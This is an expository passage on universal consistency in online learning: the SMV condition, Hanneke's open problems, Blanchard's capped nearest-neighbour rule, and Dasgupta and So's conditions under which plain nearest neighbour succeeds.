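No method can guarantee that the individual errors go to zero for every stationary ergodic process. Bailey and Boris Ryabko established this result, and Györfi and colleagues give a short proof. A hidden process moves from state 0 to 1 to 2, and from then on either advances by one state or returns to 0, with equal probability. The forecaster sees only a label for each state. For any forecasting method, one can choose the labels of the odd states, one after another, so that each contradicts what the method expects when the process first reaches the preceding state. With probability at least 1/8, the estimated probability is then wrong by at least 1/4 infinitely often. But first reaching state 2k takes on the order of 4ᵏ rounds, so only about log T of these first visits occur by round T, too few to affect the average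 error. *Forward Estimation for Ergodic Time Series* (Morvai and Weiss, 2005) presents a simple procedure whose average error goes to zero for every stationary ergodic series with finitely many possible values. For a subclass of these series, its individual errors also go to zero.

These estimators show what is possible but need unrealistic amounts of data. Györfi, Lugosi and Morvai (1999), in *A simple randomized algorithm for sequential prediction of ergodic time series*, replaced them with a vote among simple predictors, or *experts*. Expert k finds all earlier occurrences of the last k labels and predicts the label that most often came next. The learner gives each expert a weight that shrinks exponentially with its mistakes, predicts at random in proportion to the weights, and resets them whenever the round number reaches a power of two. On any series whatsoever, its expected share of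 mistakes after n rounds exceeds that of the best expert by at most

2.01 · √((log₂ n + 1)/n).

This is 21 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 0.9 after a million. The proof needs ergodicity only to show that the best expert approaches L*. There is no general rate for this step, but for Markov processes of order m, where the next label depends only on the previous m labels, the excess over L* is at most of order √(2ᵐ log n / n), even though the learner does not know m.

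The method also works when the learner sees a point before each prediction. The experts then compare recent labels and the cells that contain the recent and current points, using finer and finer partitions. If the pairs of points and labels are jointly stationary and ergodic, and the points lie in a Euclidean space, the share of mistakes tends to the best loss given the past and the current point. That loss is zero when a fixed function produces the labels, so this one rule is strongly universally consistent under every stationary ergodic process of such points. The rule can also predict patterns that no fixed function captures. For example, if the point never changes and the labels alternate, every fixed function is wrong half the time, while an expert that uses the last label soon stops making mistakes. For series without points, *Universal Densities Exist for Every Finite Reference Measure*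 (2022) extends universal prediction to labels with countably many possible values.

The outcome is different if the learner must produce a fixed predictor from the first n pairs and is judged by that predictor's risk on a fresh pair with the same distribution. *Limits to classification and regression estimation from ergodic processes* (Nobel, 1999) proved that no procedure is consistent, even in the weak sense, for every stationary ergodic process of pairs with binary labels. The vote among experts is not subject to this limit because it keeps receiving labels, may use recent history, and has to do well only on average over time. Nobel's theorem also doesn't conflict with Hanneke's result on CRF, which concerns noiseless labels and lets the learner choose its rule with knowledge of the process. If the function to be estimated is sufficiently smooth, a single procedure can succeed on stationary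 ergodic data without any mixing assumption. *Strongly-Consistent Nonparametric Forecasting and Regression for Stationary Ergodic Sequences* gives such a procedure, but without a guaranteed rate of convergence.

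## Which processes can be learned for every target function?

In a process with convergent relative frequencies, visits to new cells of any partition become rare, which lets a learner succeed. Hanneke made this rarity a separate condition, Condition 2, which Blanchard and Cosson (2021) call *sublinear measurable visits* (SMV) in *Universal Online Learning with Bounded Loss*. A process can be learned for every target function if and only if it satisfies SMV.

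To state it, take any partition of the space into countably many measurable cells, and let N(T) be the number of cells that contain at least one of the first T points. A process satisfies SMV if, for every such partition,

P( N(T)/T → 0 ) = 1.

The theorem is that a process is learnable if and only if it satisfies SMV. It holds for every bounded loss, apart from the trivial loss that is always zero, and in every separable metric space, meaning one in which some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. Hanneke proved that SMV is necessary and later offered $1,000 for an answer to whether it is also sufficient in Euclidean spaces. Blanchard proved that it is. (Unbounded losses need a much stricter condition.)

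The SMV condition has to hold for every partition. If the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into ten equal cells, the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … visits at most ten cells. It still violates SMV, because another partition puts each number 1/t in its own cell.

But the condition applies to each partition separately, so the probability-zero set of exceptional realisations may differ between partitions, just as it may differ between target functions in the definition of learnability.

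### How fast new points may arrive

For a fixed sequence, N(T) is largest when every point that occurs has its own cell, so SMV means that the number of distinct points grows more slowly than T. In an example from Hanneke, the sequence moves to a new point in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its point in round t is point number ⌊log₂(2t)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. The table compares this sequence with four others.

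| Sequence | Distinct points in 1,000 rounds | Distinct points in a million rounds | Share after a million rounds | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point number ⌊log₂(2t)⌋ at time t | 10 | 20 | 0.002% | Yes |
| New point at every perfect square | 31 | 1,000 | 0.1% | Yes |
| About T/ln T distinct points by round T | 145 | 72,400 | 7.2% | Yes |
| New point in every hundredth round | 10 | 10,000 | 1% | No |
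| New point in every second round | 500 | 500,000 | 50% | No |

In the learnable rows, the share of distinct points is also an upper limit on the memorising rule's share of mistakes. In the third row, this limit falls to zero very slowly and is still 3.6 per cent after a trillion rounds. In the fourth row, the share of distinct points is lower than in the third after a million rounds, but it stays at 1 per cent, so with coin-toss labels every rule errs in at least about 0.5 per cent of rounds. The first and fourth sequences have the same number of distinct points after 1,000 rounds and differ only in their long-run behaviour.

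The doubling sequence also shows how much weaker SMV is than convergent relative frequencies. At the end of each block, the current point accounts for more than half of all rounds so far, and the process never returns to it. So for any fixed k, the first k points take up a vanishing share of the rounds. The argument for convergent relative frequencies relied on the opposite, that the first k cells hold almost all of the long-run probability. In the doubling sequence, new points are rare simply because the process stays at each one for a long time.

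### Why no rule can do without the condition

To prove necessity, Hanneke shows that for every rule and every process that violates SMV, there is a target function on which the rule fails. The proof starts from the fact that N(T) is also the number of rounds, up to T, in which the current point enters a cell that no earlier point has visited, because each visited cell has exactly one first visit.

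1. Since the process violates SMV, there is a partition A₁, A₂, … for which N(T)/T fails to converge to zero with positive probability. The upper limit of N(T)/T, the highest level to which it keeps returning, is then positive with positive probability. Its expected value is some number c > 0.
2. Toss a fair coin for each cell, independently of the process, and give every point in the cell the resulting label. Hanneke draws a single number κ uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1 and uses its i-th binary digit as the label of cell Aᵢ. For each κ, this defines a target function f_κ. It is measurable, because the set of points with label 1 is a union of countably many cells.
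3. Consider a round in which the process visits a cell for the first time. The prediction depends on the points, the rule's own random bits and the labels of cells visited earlier. None of these contains any information about the coin for the current cell, so the prediction is wrong with probability exactly one half.
4. Given the points, the expected number of mistakes in the first T rounds is therefore at least N(T)/2. Mistakes on later visits can only add to it.
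5. It follows that the upper limit of M(T)/T, averaged over the points and over κ, is at least c/2. This step needs a form of Fatou's lemma: since the loss is bounded, the average of the upper limits is at least the upper limit of the averages.
6. An average cannot exceed all of the values that go into it, so for at least one κ the expected upper limit of M(T)/T is c/2 or more. With that f_κ as the target function, the rule's share of mistakes fails to converge to zero with positive probability.

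For the sequence with a new point in every second round, c is 1/2, so every rule has a target function for which the rule's expected share of mistakes is at least 1/4 infinitely often.

The fifth step is needed because the bad rounds may differ from one labelling to another. A bound on the average number of mistakes at each separate round does not by itself guarantee a single labelling that is bad at infinitely many rounds.

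The law of large numbers gives a stronger conclusion. Given the points, the mistakes on first visits behave like independent tosses of a fair coin, so in the long run the rule errs on half of them. For almost every κ, then, the rule fails on almost every realisation in which new cells do not become rare. The exceptional values of κ for countably many rules still have total probability zero, so for any countable collection of rules there is a single labelling on which they all fail.

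### What unlearnable means

"Unlearnable" means that each rule has a bad target function, not that one target function defeats every rule.

A learner can handle even infinitely many target functions on an unlearnable process, provided that they form a list f₁, f₂, …. In each round it predicts with the first function on the list that agrees with every label so far. Each mistake eliminates at least one function but never the true function fᵢ, so the learner makes at most i − 1 mistakes on any sequence. The functions that some computer program computes form such a list, so this rule learns all of them on the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, although the rule itself need not be computable. The difficulty of learning every function on that sequence comes from the uncountably many others.

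A process can be unlearnable even when failure is unlikely, because strong consistency requires the share of mistakes to vanish with probability one. Suppose a process follows 1, 2, 3, … with probability 0.01 and otherwise repeats one point forever. It violates SMV, so it is unlearnable, but the memorising rule still makes at most one mistake on 99 per cent of realisations, for every target function.

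The theorem also guarantees nothing about any finite number of rounds. A sequence that goes through a million different points and then repeats the last one forever is learnable, but if coin tosses set the labels, any rule would be wrong in about half of the first million rounds.

### Why memory is enough in countable spaces

If the space is countable, SMV applies to the partition that puts each point in its own cell. This partition gives the strictest condition, because no other partition can have more visited cells than there are distinct points. SMV is then equivalent to the number of distinct points being o(T) with probability one, which is all the memorising rule needs.

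The argument extends to fixed sequences in any space. A fixed sequence contains only countably many points, so each can have its own cell, and all points outside the sequence can form one more cell.

This works because the partition into single points determines whether the process satisfies SMV, and every target function is constant on its cells, so the learner can use it without knowing anything about the function. An uncountable space has no countable partition that works for every target function, because some cell must contain at least two points, and some target function gives them different labels.

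Every binary target function is constant on each cell of a two-cell partition, which separates the points with label 1 from those with label 0. A learner given this partition would need only two labels, but the partition already determines the function up to a swap of the two labels.

In an uncountable space, having o(T) distinct points is still sufficient for SMV, since each visited cell contains at least one of them, but it is no longer necessary. Independent uniform draws satisfy SMV even though every point is new.

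Two processes on the real line show what SMV measures instead. Both consist of blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds. Within each block, the points are drawn independently and uniformly from a single interval. The first process alternates between the interval from 0 to 1 and the interval from 1 to 2. Its relative frequencies do not converge and it never repeats a point, but it is learnable because it combines two i.i.d. sequences, and new cells become rare in each.

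The second process uses a new interval for every block, drawing the points of block k from the interval between k and k + 1. It enters a new interval only about 20 times in the first million rounds, yet it violates SMV. If, for each k, the k-th interval is divided into 4ᵏ equal pieces and each piece is a cell, then a draw in block k has less than a 2⁻ᵏ chance of landing in a piece with an earlier point, because the block has only 2ᵏ⁻¹ rounds. Almost every draw in a late block therefore lands in a new cell. A target function can be so much more irregular in each interval than in the one before that even the longer blocks do not supply enough labels to learn it.

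### Using a partition that the learner does not know

Proving that SMV is sufficient in an uncountable space requires a prediction rule that works without a partition and a way to relate the rule's mistakes to first visits. Blanchard and Cosson do this for a simple case. The points lie on the real line, the target function gives label 1 to every number at or above a threshold a, and the learner copies the label of the nearest earlier point.

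The learner does not know a, but the proof can use it. To the right of a, the cells are the intervals from a + 2ⁱ to a + 2ⁱ⁺¹ for every integer i, so they get shorter towards a. The cells to the left are their mirror images, and a has its own cell.

Suppose the current point lies to the right of a, and an earlier point lies in the same cell. The two are less than 2ⁱ apart, so the nearest earlier point is also less than 2ⁱ away. The threshold is at least 2ⁱ away, so the nearest earlier point is on the same side of it and has the correct label. The same argument applies to the left of a, so the rule can err only on a first visit to a cell. It therefore makes at most N(T) mistakes, which is o(T) by SMV.

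An example from the same authors shows how the rule can fail without SMV. Let Xₜ = (−1/3)ᵗ, so the points are −1/3, 1/9, −1/27, …, and let the threshold be 0. The nearest earlier point is always the previous one, which lies on the other side of 0, so the rule errs in every round after the first. The sequence violates SMV because consecutive points on the same side differ by a factor of nine, while each cell spans only a factor of two, so every point enters a new cell.

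The argument extends to finite unions of intervals, because a mistake on the union is also a mistake on at least one of them. To cover general measurable sets, it must also handle countable unions, where infinitely many small shares of mistakes may add up to a large one. Nearest neighbour can fail on such unions, and Blanchard proved sufficiency with a modified version.

Blanchard first treats the interval from 0 to 1. The result extends to many other spaces because SMV refers only to measurable sets, not distances. A theorem of Kuratowski gives a one-to-one map between this interval and any Euclidean space or, more generally, any uncountable space of the kind that probability theory normally uses, and the map preserves measurable sets. A learner in such a space can map each point to the interval and use the rule there. A separate proof covers all separable metric spaces directly.

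### The weak version

For weak consistency, the matching condition on the process replaces N(T) by its expected value. For every countable measurable partition,

E[ N(T) ] / T → 0.

Hanneke used the same coin-toss argument to show that this condition is necessary for weak universal consistency, and Blanchard showed that it is sufficient. SMV implies the weak condition because N(T)/T always lies between 0 and 1. Every process in a finite space satisfies both conditions, but every infinite space has some processes that satisfy only the weak one.

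The earlier process with doubling blocks is such a case. Block k consists entirely of new points with probability 1/k, so the expected share of new points by the end of block K is roughly 1/K for large K, and the weak condition holds.

For the strong condition, what matters is whether bad blocks ever stop. The chance that none occurs from block K + 1 to block m is

(1 − 1/(K + 1)) · (1 − 1/(K + 2)) · … · (1 − 1/m) = K/m,

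since each factor equals (k − 1)/k and almost everything cancels. After block 20, for example, there is an even chance of another bad block by the end of block 40, which is about 1.1 trillion rounds into the process. As m grows, K/m goes to zero for every K, so another bad block always follows with probability one. Each lifts N(T)/T above one half again, so the process violates SMV.

The outcome depends on how quickly the probabilities fall. If block k is bad with probability 1/k² instead of 1/k, the probabilities sum to a finite value, and by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma only finitely many bad blocks occur. The process then visits only finitely many points, and the memorising rule is strongly consistent.

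### Why the choice of loss does not matter

SMV does not depend on the labels or the loss, so the theorem implies that the same processes are learnable whether the labels are binary, whole numbers or points on a scale, as long as the loss is bounded. The proof of sufficiency relies on this equivalence, since Blanchard proves the result for binary labels and then uses a reduction by Blanchard and Cosson to extend it to all others.

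Binary labels are the easiest case. A learner that works for another loss can encode 0 and 1 as two labels a distance d > 0 apart and round each prediction to the closer one. If the loss is a distance, an answer that is wrong after rounding must come from a prediction with a loss of at least d/2. So if the average loss vanishes, the share of wrong binary answers does too.

The hardest case is 0-1 loss with countably many labels. Any other label space that the theorem covers contains a list of labels that comes arbitrarily close to every label. Given ε > 0, the learner can replace each label with the number of the first listed label within ε of it, and predict these numbers. The loss is at most ε whenever the predicted number is right. Wrong predictions occur in a vanishing share of rounds and their loss is bounded, so the long-run average loss is at most ε. Combining such rules for ε = 1/2,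 1/4, 1/8, … brings it down to zero.

The remaining step was to go from two labels to countably many. Hanneke had already done this for any finite number of labels, and for every loss under which, for every ε > 0, finitely many labels come within ε of all the others, such as the distance between numbers from 0 to 1. With k labels, the learner runs k binary rules, each of which predicts whether the label is a particular one. The combined prediction can be wrong only if at least one rule is wrong, so its share of mistakes is at most the sum of the k rules' shares, which vanishes. This argument fails with infinitely many labels because, although each rule's share of mistakes still goes to zero, it may do so later and later for successive labels, and the sum need not vanish.

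Blanchard and Cosson's learner predicts whether the label belongs to various sets, then uses those predictions to choose a single label. Let σ be a random set that contains each label independently with probability one half. For each possible σ, the learner trains the binary rule to predict whether the current label belongs to σ. It then scores each candidate label i by the probability over σ that the binary prediction matches whether i belongs to σ. If any label scores more than 3/4, the learner predicts the first such label, and otherwise it predicts 0.

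If the binary rule made no mistakes, the correct label would score 1. Every other label would score 1/2, because σ contains both or neither of two different labels with probability one half. If the binary rule is wrong in the current round for a proportion q of the sets, the correct label scores 1 − q and every other label scores at most 1/2 + q. When q is below 1/4, only the correct label exceeds the threshold. With three labels, for example, there are eight possible sets. If the binary rule is wrong for one of them, the correct label scores 7/8 and the others score at most 5/8.

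For each fixed σ, the binary rule's share of mistakes goes to zero with probability one. On almost every realisation, it therefore goes to zero for almost all sets σ, and so the average of q over the rounds also goes to zero. The proportion of rounds in which q is at least 1/4 is at most four times this average, so it goes to zero too. (Blanchard and Cosson use slightly different constants.) Because the argument averages over sets, the binary tasks don't all have to converge at the same speed, since a small proportion of slow sets cannot change the outcome of the vote.

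The construction in general requires a lot of computation, although the paper describes it as practical. It uses subsets of the labels seen so far, and m labels have 2ᵐ subsets, which is 1,024 for ten labels and more than a billion for thirty. This computation is unnecessary for any rule that chooses an earlier point by looking only at the points and then copies its label, as nearest neighbour does. The copied label scores 1 and every other label scores 1/2, so the construction returns the original rule. If such a rule is universally consistent for binary labels under some process, the same rule is universally consistent under that process for every other bounded loss that the theorem covers.

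## Is there one rule that learns every learnable process?

A learner that does not know its process needs a single rule that works on every process satisfying SMV. In 2021 Hanneke asked whether such a rule exists, in an open problem at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) with a $5,000 prize. The same paper included the $1,000 question of whether SMV is sufficient. Both prizes were for Euclidean spaces.

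A year later, Blanchard answered yes to both questions by showing that a slightly modified nearest-neighbour rule succeeds on every process satisfying SMV. This one result is enough because no rule succeeds on any other process. COLT's *Paper Awards* (2022) list the paper as runner-up for best student paper.

The plain nearest-neighbour rule had been the natural candidate, but it does not learn every learnable process. Blanchard found a learnable process on the interval from 0 to 1 where it fails as badly as possible. The rule does learn every target function on i.i.d. points in Euclidean space, and every finite union of intervals on any learnable process on the line.

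### A process that defeats nearest neighbour

A *dyadic fraction* is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, such as 3/8. The target function labels dyadic fractions 1 and all other numbers 0. The process consists of blocks, each with a random dyadic fraction followed by a run of other points that quickly converge to it.

Block k starts in round nₖ = ⌊k(1 + ln k)⌋, so the blocks start in rounds 1, 3, 6, 9, 13, 16 and so on. Its first point, Dₖ, is a uniform draw from the odd multiples of 1/2^(k²) between 0 and 1. An independent uniform draw Uₖ from the whole interval then determines the rest of the block. The i-th point after Dₖ is

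Dₖ + (Uₖ − Dₖ) / (2^(nₖ) · 4ⁱ).

For example, block 3 occupies rounds 6 to 8. If D₃ = 201/512 ≈ 0.39258 and U₃ = 0.9, the next two points are about 0.39456 and 0.39307. The last point is about 0.0005 from D₃ and 0.0015 from the second point.

In every run, each point is a quarter as far from the fraction as the previous point was, so it is three times as far from the previous point as from the fraction. Points from earlier blocks are usually even further away. The probability that any of them lies within 2^(−nₖ) of Dₖ is at most 2nₖ/2^(nₖ), and these probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one this happens in only finitely many blocks. In all other blocks, the fraction is the nearest neighbour of every later point in its block. With probability one, none of those later points is a dyadic fraction, so the rule copies the label 1 and is wrong each time.

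The runs slowly get longer, so the fractions take up a vanishing share of the rounds and the rule's share of mistakes tends to 1. After a million blocks, or about 14.8 million rounds, the share of mistakes is at least about 93 per cent. But a rule that always answers 0 would err only on the fractions.

The process is learnable because it has convergent relative frequencies. The share of time it spends in any measurable set converges to the set's total length, as if the points were independent uniform draws. This happens because a single point in a run, averaged over all possible values of Dₖ and Uₖ, has an almost exactly uniform distribution. In block 10, for example, the possible fractions are 2⁻⁹⁹ apart, while the third point after the fraction can lie anywhere in a range of width 2⁻³⁹ around it, so the ranges for different fractions overlap heavily. Points in the same block depend strongly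 on one another, but different blocks are independent, and their lengths grow slowly enough for a law of large numbers to apply.

A single fraction is an interval of length zero, so nearest neighbour learns any function that labels only one fraction 1. The target function here combines countably many such functions, and the short runs of mistakes that nearest neighbour makes on them together take up almost all rounds.

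### Taking a vote does not help

With noisy i.i.d. labels, the usual remedy for an unrepresentative neighbour is a majority vote among many neighbours. Blanchard shows that this remedy fails too if the number of voters in round n, written kₙ, satisfies

kₙ = o( n / (log n)^(1+δ) ) for some δ > 0.

This covers any fixed number of neighbours, as well as √n and n/(log n)². In round one million, √n is 1,000 and n/(log n)² is about 5,200.

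The modified process starts each block with a cluster of neighbouring dyadic fractions instead of one. The cluster is large enough to contain all kₙ nearest neighbours of every point in the run that follows, so the vote is unanimous and wrong. The run must be much longer than the cluster so that the fractions take up a vanishing share of the rounds. The growth condition on kₙ allows a large enough cluster and a long enough run. It excludes some choices of kₙ that work for i.i.d. data. For example, kₙ = n/log n satisfies Stone's conditions but grows too fast for Blanchard's theorem.

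### Limiting how often a point can be copied

Blanchard's remedy is to stop using a point once the rule has copied its label k times. The resulting rule, *k-capped 1-nearest-neighbour* (kC1NN), keeps a store of points with a counter for each. In round 1 it predicts 0 and stores the point. In every later round it does the following:

1. If the current point has occurred before, predict the label recorded then, and leave the store and the counters unchanged.
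2. Otherwise, predict the label of the nearest stored point and add 1 to that point's counter.
3. If the counter has reached k, delete that point from the store.
4. Store the current point with its counter at 0.

The rule remembers the labels of deleted points for step 1, so it can err only on points it has never seen before.

The table traces the rule with k = 2 on the dyadic target function. The numbers in brackets are the counters after the round.

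| Round | Point | Nearest stored point | Prediction | Label | Store after the round | Plain nearest neighbour predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | none | 0 | 1 | 0.5 (0) | 0 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 (1), 0.66 (0) | 1 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.66 (0), 0.54 (0) | 1 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 (0), 0.54 (1), 0.51 (0) | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | repeat | 1 | 1 | unchanged | 1 |
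| 6 | 0.5025 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 (0), 0.54 (1), 0.51 (1), 0.5025 (0) | 1 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 (0), 0.51 (1), 0.5025 (0), 0.53 (0) | 0 |
| 8 | 0.545 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 (0), 0.51 (1), 0.5025 (0), 0.53 (1), 0.545 (0) | 0 |

The capped rule makes three mistakes and the plain rule makes five. After round 3, the point 0.5 can no longer cause the capped rule to make mistakes, but the rule still recognises it in round 5. In round 7 the rule deletes 0.54, even though that point had caused no mistakes, because the rule counts every use of a point, whether or not the copied label was right.

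Deletion can therefore cause mistakes. Suppose the label is 1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and 0 elsewhere, and the points are 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.52. The rule copies the label of 0.5 to predict both 0.9 and 0.1, so it deletes 0.5 and then labels 0.52 wrongly. Plain nearest neighbour keeps 0.5 and labels 0.52 correctly.

On Blanchard's process, every mistake involves exactly one dyadic fraction, either as the current point or as the point whose label the rule copies. With k = 2, each fraction is involved in at most three mistakes, one when it arrives and two when the rule copies its label. After a million blocks, the share of mistakes is at most about 20 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero.

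A cap of 1 would be too strict. The rule would delete each stored point after one use and replace it with the current point, so the store would never hold more than one point, and the rule would always repeat the label of the last new point. On independent uniform draws, with one label for each half of the interval, it would be wrong half the time. With a cap of k = 2, more than half of all distinct points are always in the store, because n distinct points lead to only n − 1 uses and a point is deleted only after two uses.

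### Why the rule learns an interval

To prove that the capped rule works on every process satisfying SMV, Blanchard first takes k = 4 and the target function that gives label 1 to every number up to 1/2. Suppose the rule's share of mistakes does not go to zero on some realisation. Then for some ε > 0 there are arbitrarily late rounds T by which the rule has made M ≥ εT mistakes. Blanchard finds a partition such that, for every large enough T of this kind, the process has visited at least M/8 of its cells by round T. If this happens with positive probability, the process violates SMV.

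We link each new point to the stored point whose label the rule copied. Except for a possible mistake in round 1, the rule makes a mistake exactly when this link crosses 1/2. We can assume that at least half of the mistakes occur at points to the left of 1/2, since the other case is symmetric. Cutting the crossing links splits the left-hand points into separate trees, and each mistake on the left is the root of one.

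A tree is *good* if points on the right copied each of its members at most once. Any other tree has a member that caused at least two mistakes on the right. At most M/2 mistakes occur on the right, so at most M/4 trees are not good, which leaves at least M/4 good trees.

The stored members of the good trees lie in order along the line, with later trees closer to 1/2. When a root arrives, its nearest stored point is on the right, so no stored left-hand point lies between the root and 1/2. The root must also be at least halfway from the previous tree to 1/2, because otherwise a point of the previous tree would be nearer.

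Later members of the tree may lie further back. But each copies a member of its own tree, not one of the previous tree, so each link can at most halve the distance to the previous tree. The cap limits how often this halving can occur before the proof reaches a stored point. The rule deletes a point only after four uses, and in a good tree at least three of these come from the tree itself. If the rule has deleted all points in the first g generations, the tree therefore has at least 3ᵍ members. Since there are at most T points, some stored member is at most about log₃ T links from the root. Up to a constant factor, all points on the path to it keep at least a fraction

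2^(−log₃ T) ≈ T^(−0.63)

of the distance from the previous tree to 1/2. At least one point on this path is in the store at any time, so the next tree has to lie beyond the one furthest from 1/2.

Each good tree therefore reduces the remaining distance from 1/2 by at least a fraction of order T^(−0.63). There are at least M/4 good trees, and M is at least εT, so after half of them the distance is at most about e^(−cT^0.37), where the constant c > 0 depends on ε.

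The partition has cell boundaries at distances 1/2, 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on from 1/2, on both sides. Moving from the j-th boundary to the next reduces the distance by a fraction 1/(j + 1). When j is much larger than T^0.63, this fraction is smaller than the fractional reduction from one good tree to the next, so no two good trees can share a cell. The second half of the good trees are all close enough to 1/2 for this to apply, so they occupy at least M/8 different cells, as claimed. The same argument works for any other threshold, with the cells arranged around it.

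The argument works only if k is at least 4. With k = 3, a deleted point might have only two children in its tree, and the fraction would fall from T^(−0.63) to about 1/T. A number of steps proportional to T would then be guaranteed to reduce the distance to 1/2 by only a constant factor.

### From intervals to every measurable set

For a given process, the rule learns a set if it learns the set's indicator function, which gives label 1 inside the set and 0 outside. If the rule learns a set, it also learns the complement, because it chooses which point to copy without looking at the labels. It learns finite unions of learned sets for the same reason as plain nearest neighbour. If it also learns countable unions of disjoint learned sets, then it learns every measurable set, because all of them can be built from intervals by these operations.

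To prove this last step, suppose the capped rule learns each of the disjoint sets A₁, A₂, …, and let A be their union. For each i, there is a round Tᵢ after which the share of mistakes involving points in Aᵢ stays below ε/(4 · 2ⁱ), except with a small probability. In any round T, the sets with Tᵢ ≤ T together contribute at most ε/4. If the total share of mistakes is above ε/2, the sets with Tᵢ > T must contribute more than ε/4.

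The proof divides each Aᵢ into cells so small that, except with a small probability, all distinct points of Aᵢ in the first Tᵢ rounds lie in different cells. When Tᵢ > T, this covers the first T rounds, so each point of Aᵢ involved in a mistake by then has its own cell. A point can be involved in at most k + 1 mistakes, one when it arrives and k when its label is copied. The process has therefore visited at least εT/(4(k + 1)) cells, which is εT/20 for k = 4. If this keeps happening with positive probability, it contradicts SMV. Under plain nearest neighbour, one point can cause any number of mistakes, so the learner can make many mistakes even if the process visits few cells.

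### Other spaces

Kuratowski's theorem extends the result to Euclidean spaces of any dimension by mapping their points to numbers, but the learner then has to measure distances between those numbers instead of between the points. Blanchard's second proof avoids this by showing that the capped rule works with the original distances in every separable metric space, for every k ≥ 2.

This proof uses balls instead of intervals. Points in a general space have no order, so Blanchard relies on most trees being small. At least M/4 good trees share at most T ≤ M/ε points, so at least M/8 of them have no more than 8/ε points each. With k = 2, a deleted point in a good tree still has at least one child in the tree, so each good tree contains a stored point. In the small trees, a path of fewer than 8/ε links connects the root to that point.

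Suppose the stored members of two small trees lie a distance r apart. When the later tree's root arrived, the store contained some point of the earlier tree. Repeated use of the triangle inequality shows that this point was within 2^(16/ε) · r of the root. For ε = 0.1, the factor is about 10⁴⁸, but it does not grow with T. Blanchard therefore makes each cell extremely small compared with its distance from the surface of the ball. If two small trees had stored members in the same cell, the later tree's root would have been closer to the earlier tree than to the point it copied on the other side of the surface, which is impossible. Points on the surface need a second partition, whose cells shrink towards the surface.

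The rule uses only the points to choose which one to copy, so the reduction by Blanchard and Cosson extends the result to every bounded loss. Blanchard also proves that the same rule, with k = 2, is optimistically universal in the weak sense. So a learner does not need to know whether its process satisfies the strong condition or only the weak one.

### When plain nearest neighbour is enough

Blanchard's process places a run of points at distances that shrink fourfold in every round, which requires extreme precision. In *Online Consistency of the Nearest Neighbor Rule*, Dasgupta and So (2024) asked whether plain nearest neighbour also fails when the process cannot place points so precisely.

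Without any limit on the process, nearest neighbour is guaranteed a vanishing share of mistakes only for very simple functions. Suppose the target function is defined on a bounded interval, or on any other space that finitely many balls of any given size can cover. Dasgupta and So show that some sequence keeps the rule's share of mistakes from vanishing if and only if points with different labels lie arbitrarily close together. If there is a minimum distance between points with different labels, finitely many sets of smaller diameter cover the space. The rule can err at most once in each set, because every later point in the set has an earlier point within that distance, and so its nearest neighbour has the same label.

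To limit precision, Dasgupta and So compare the process with a fixed finite measure ν, such as length on the interval. They define two conditions:

- A process is *ergodically dominated* by ν if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that the long-run share of time in any set with ν-measure below δ is less than ε, with probability one.
- A process is *uniformly dominated* by ν if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that in every round the probability of landing in any set with ν-measure below δ, given all earlier points, is less than ε.

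Uniform domination implies ergodic domination, under which nearest neighbour learns every function whose boundary has ν-measure zero. A boundary point is one with differently labelled points arbitrarily close to it. Every other point has a ball around it in which the rule errs at most once. Finitely many such balls cover all but a small part of the space, and the process spends little time in the rest.

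Blanchard's process meets this condition, because its long-run share of time in each set equals the set's length. But every number between 0 and 1 is a boundary point of the dyadic target function, since every interval contains both dyadic fractions and other numbers. The process is also not uniformly dominated by length, because the fraction and the next point determine the rest of the block. Once both are known, the process lands on a single known point with probability one.

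Uniform domination is enough for every measurable function if the space is also *upper doubling*. This means that, for some number d, any ball can be covered by 2ᵈ balls of half its radius, and any ball of radius r has ν-measure at most a constant times rᵈ. Volume on a bounded region of Euclidean space satisfies both conditions.

The proof approximates the target function by one that has a negligible boundary and differs from the target only on a small set. The rule can then err on the target only if the current point lies in this set, its nearest neighbour does, or the rule also errs on the approximation. Uniform domination makes the first event rare, and the result for negligible boundaries makes the third rare. It is harder to bound how often the nearest neighbour lies in the small set, because a few stored points might be the nearest neighbours of many later ones. This happens in Blanchard's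 process, where a vanishing share of the points supplies almost all the nearest neighbours.

Dasgupta and So show that, under uniform domination, sets of small measure contain only a small share of the nearest neighbours in the long run. As new points arrive near a stored point, the region in which it is the nearest neighbour tends to shrink. If ε(δ) bounds the probability of landing in a set of measure δ, then the long-run share of nearest neighbours in that set is at most of order ε(δ) · log(1/δ). In the usual case, where ε(δ) is proportional to δ, this bound goes to zero with δ. For general ε, the proof uses a slightly sharper bound that always goes to zero with δ.

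These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. No fixed sequence is uniformly dominated by length, not even one that repeats a single point forever, yet nearest neighbour makes at most one mistake on that sequence. The capped rule covers all such learnable sequences, but its guarantee doesn't include a rate. Dasgupta and So also prove rates of convergence for the plain rule in suitable spaces, for processes in which the probability of landing in a set is at most a constant multiple of the set's measure.

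## What changes when the labels stop arriving?

The capped rule needs the true label after every round. In practice, labels often run out. A hospital might pay radiologists to label its first 10,000 scans and then rely on the resulting predictor for all later ones. Hanneke studies two settings in which the learner sees labels only for the first n points.

In *inductive* learning, the learner chooses a predictor f̂ₙ after round n and never changes it. Its loss is the share of later points that f̂ₙ gets wrong in the long run:

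L(n) = lim sup (1/m) · #{ t from n + 1 to n + m : f̂ₙ(Xₜ) ≠ f∗(Xₜ) } as m → ∞.

The formula uses the upper limit (lim sup) because the average may have no limit.

In *self-adaptive* learning, the learner still receives no labels after round n, but it sees the later points as they arrive and may revise its predictor after each one. The predictor for round t, written f̂ₙ,ₜ₋₁, depends on the first n labels and the first t − 1 points:

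L(n) = lim sup (1/m) · #{ t from n + 1 to n + m : f̂ₙ,ₜ₋₁(Xₜ) ≠ f∗(Xₜ) } as m → ∞.

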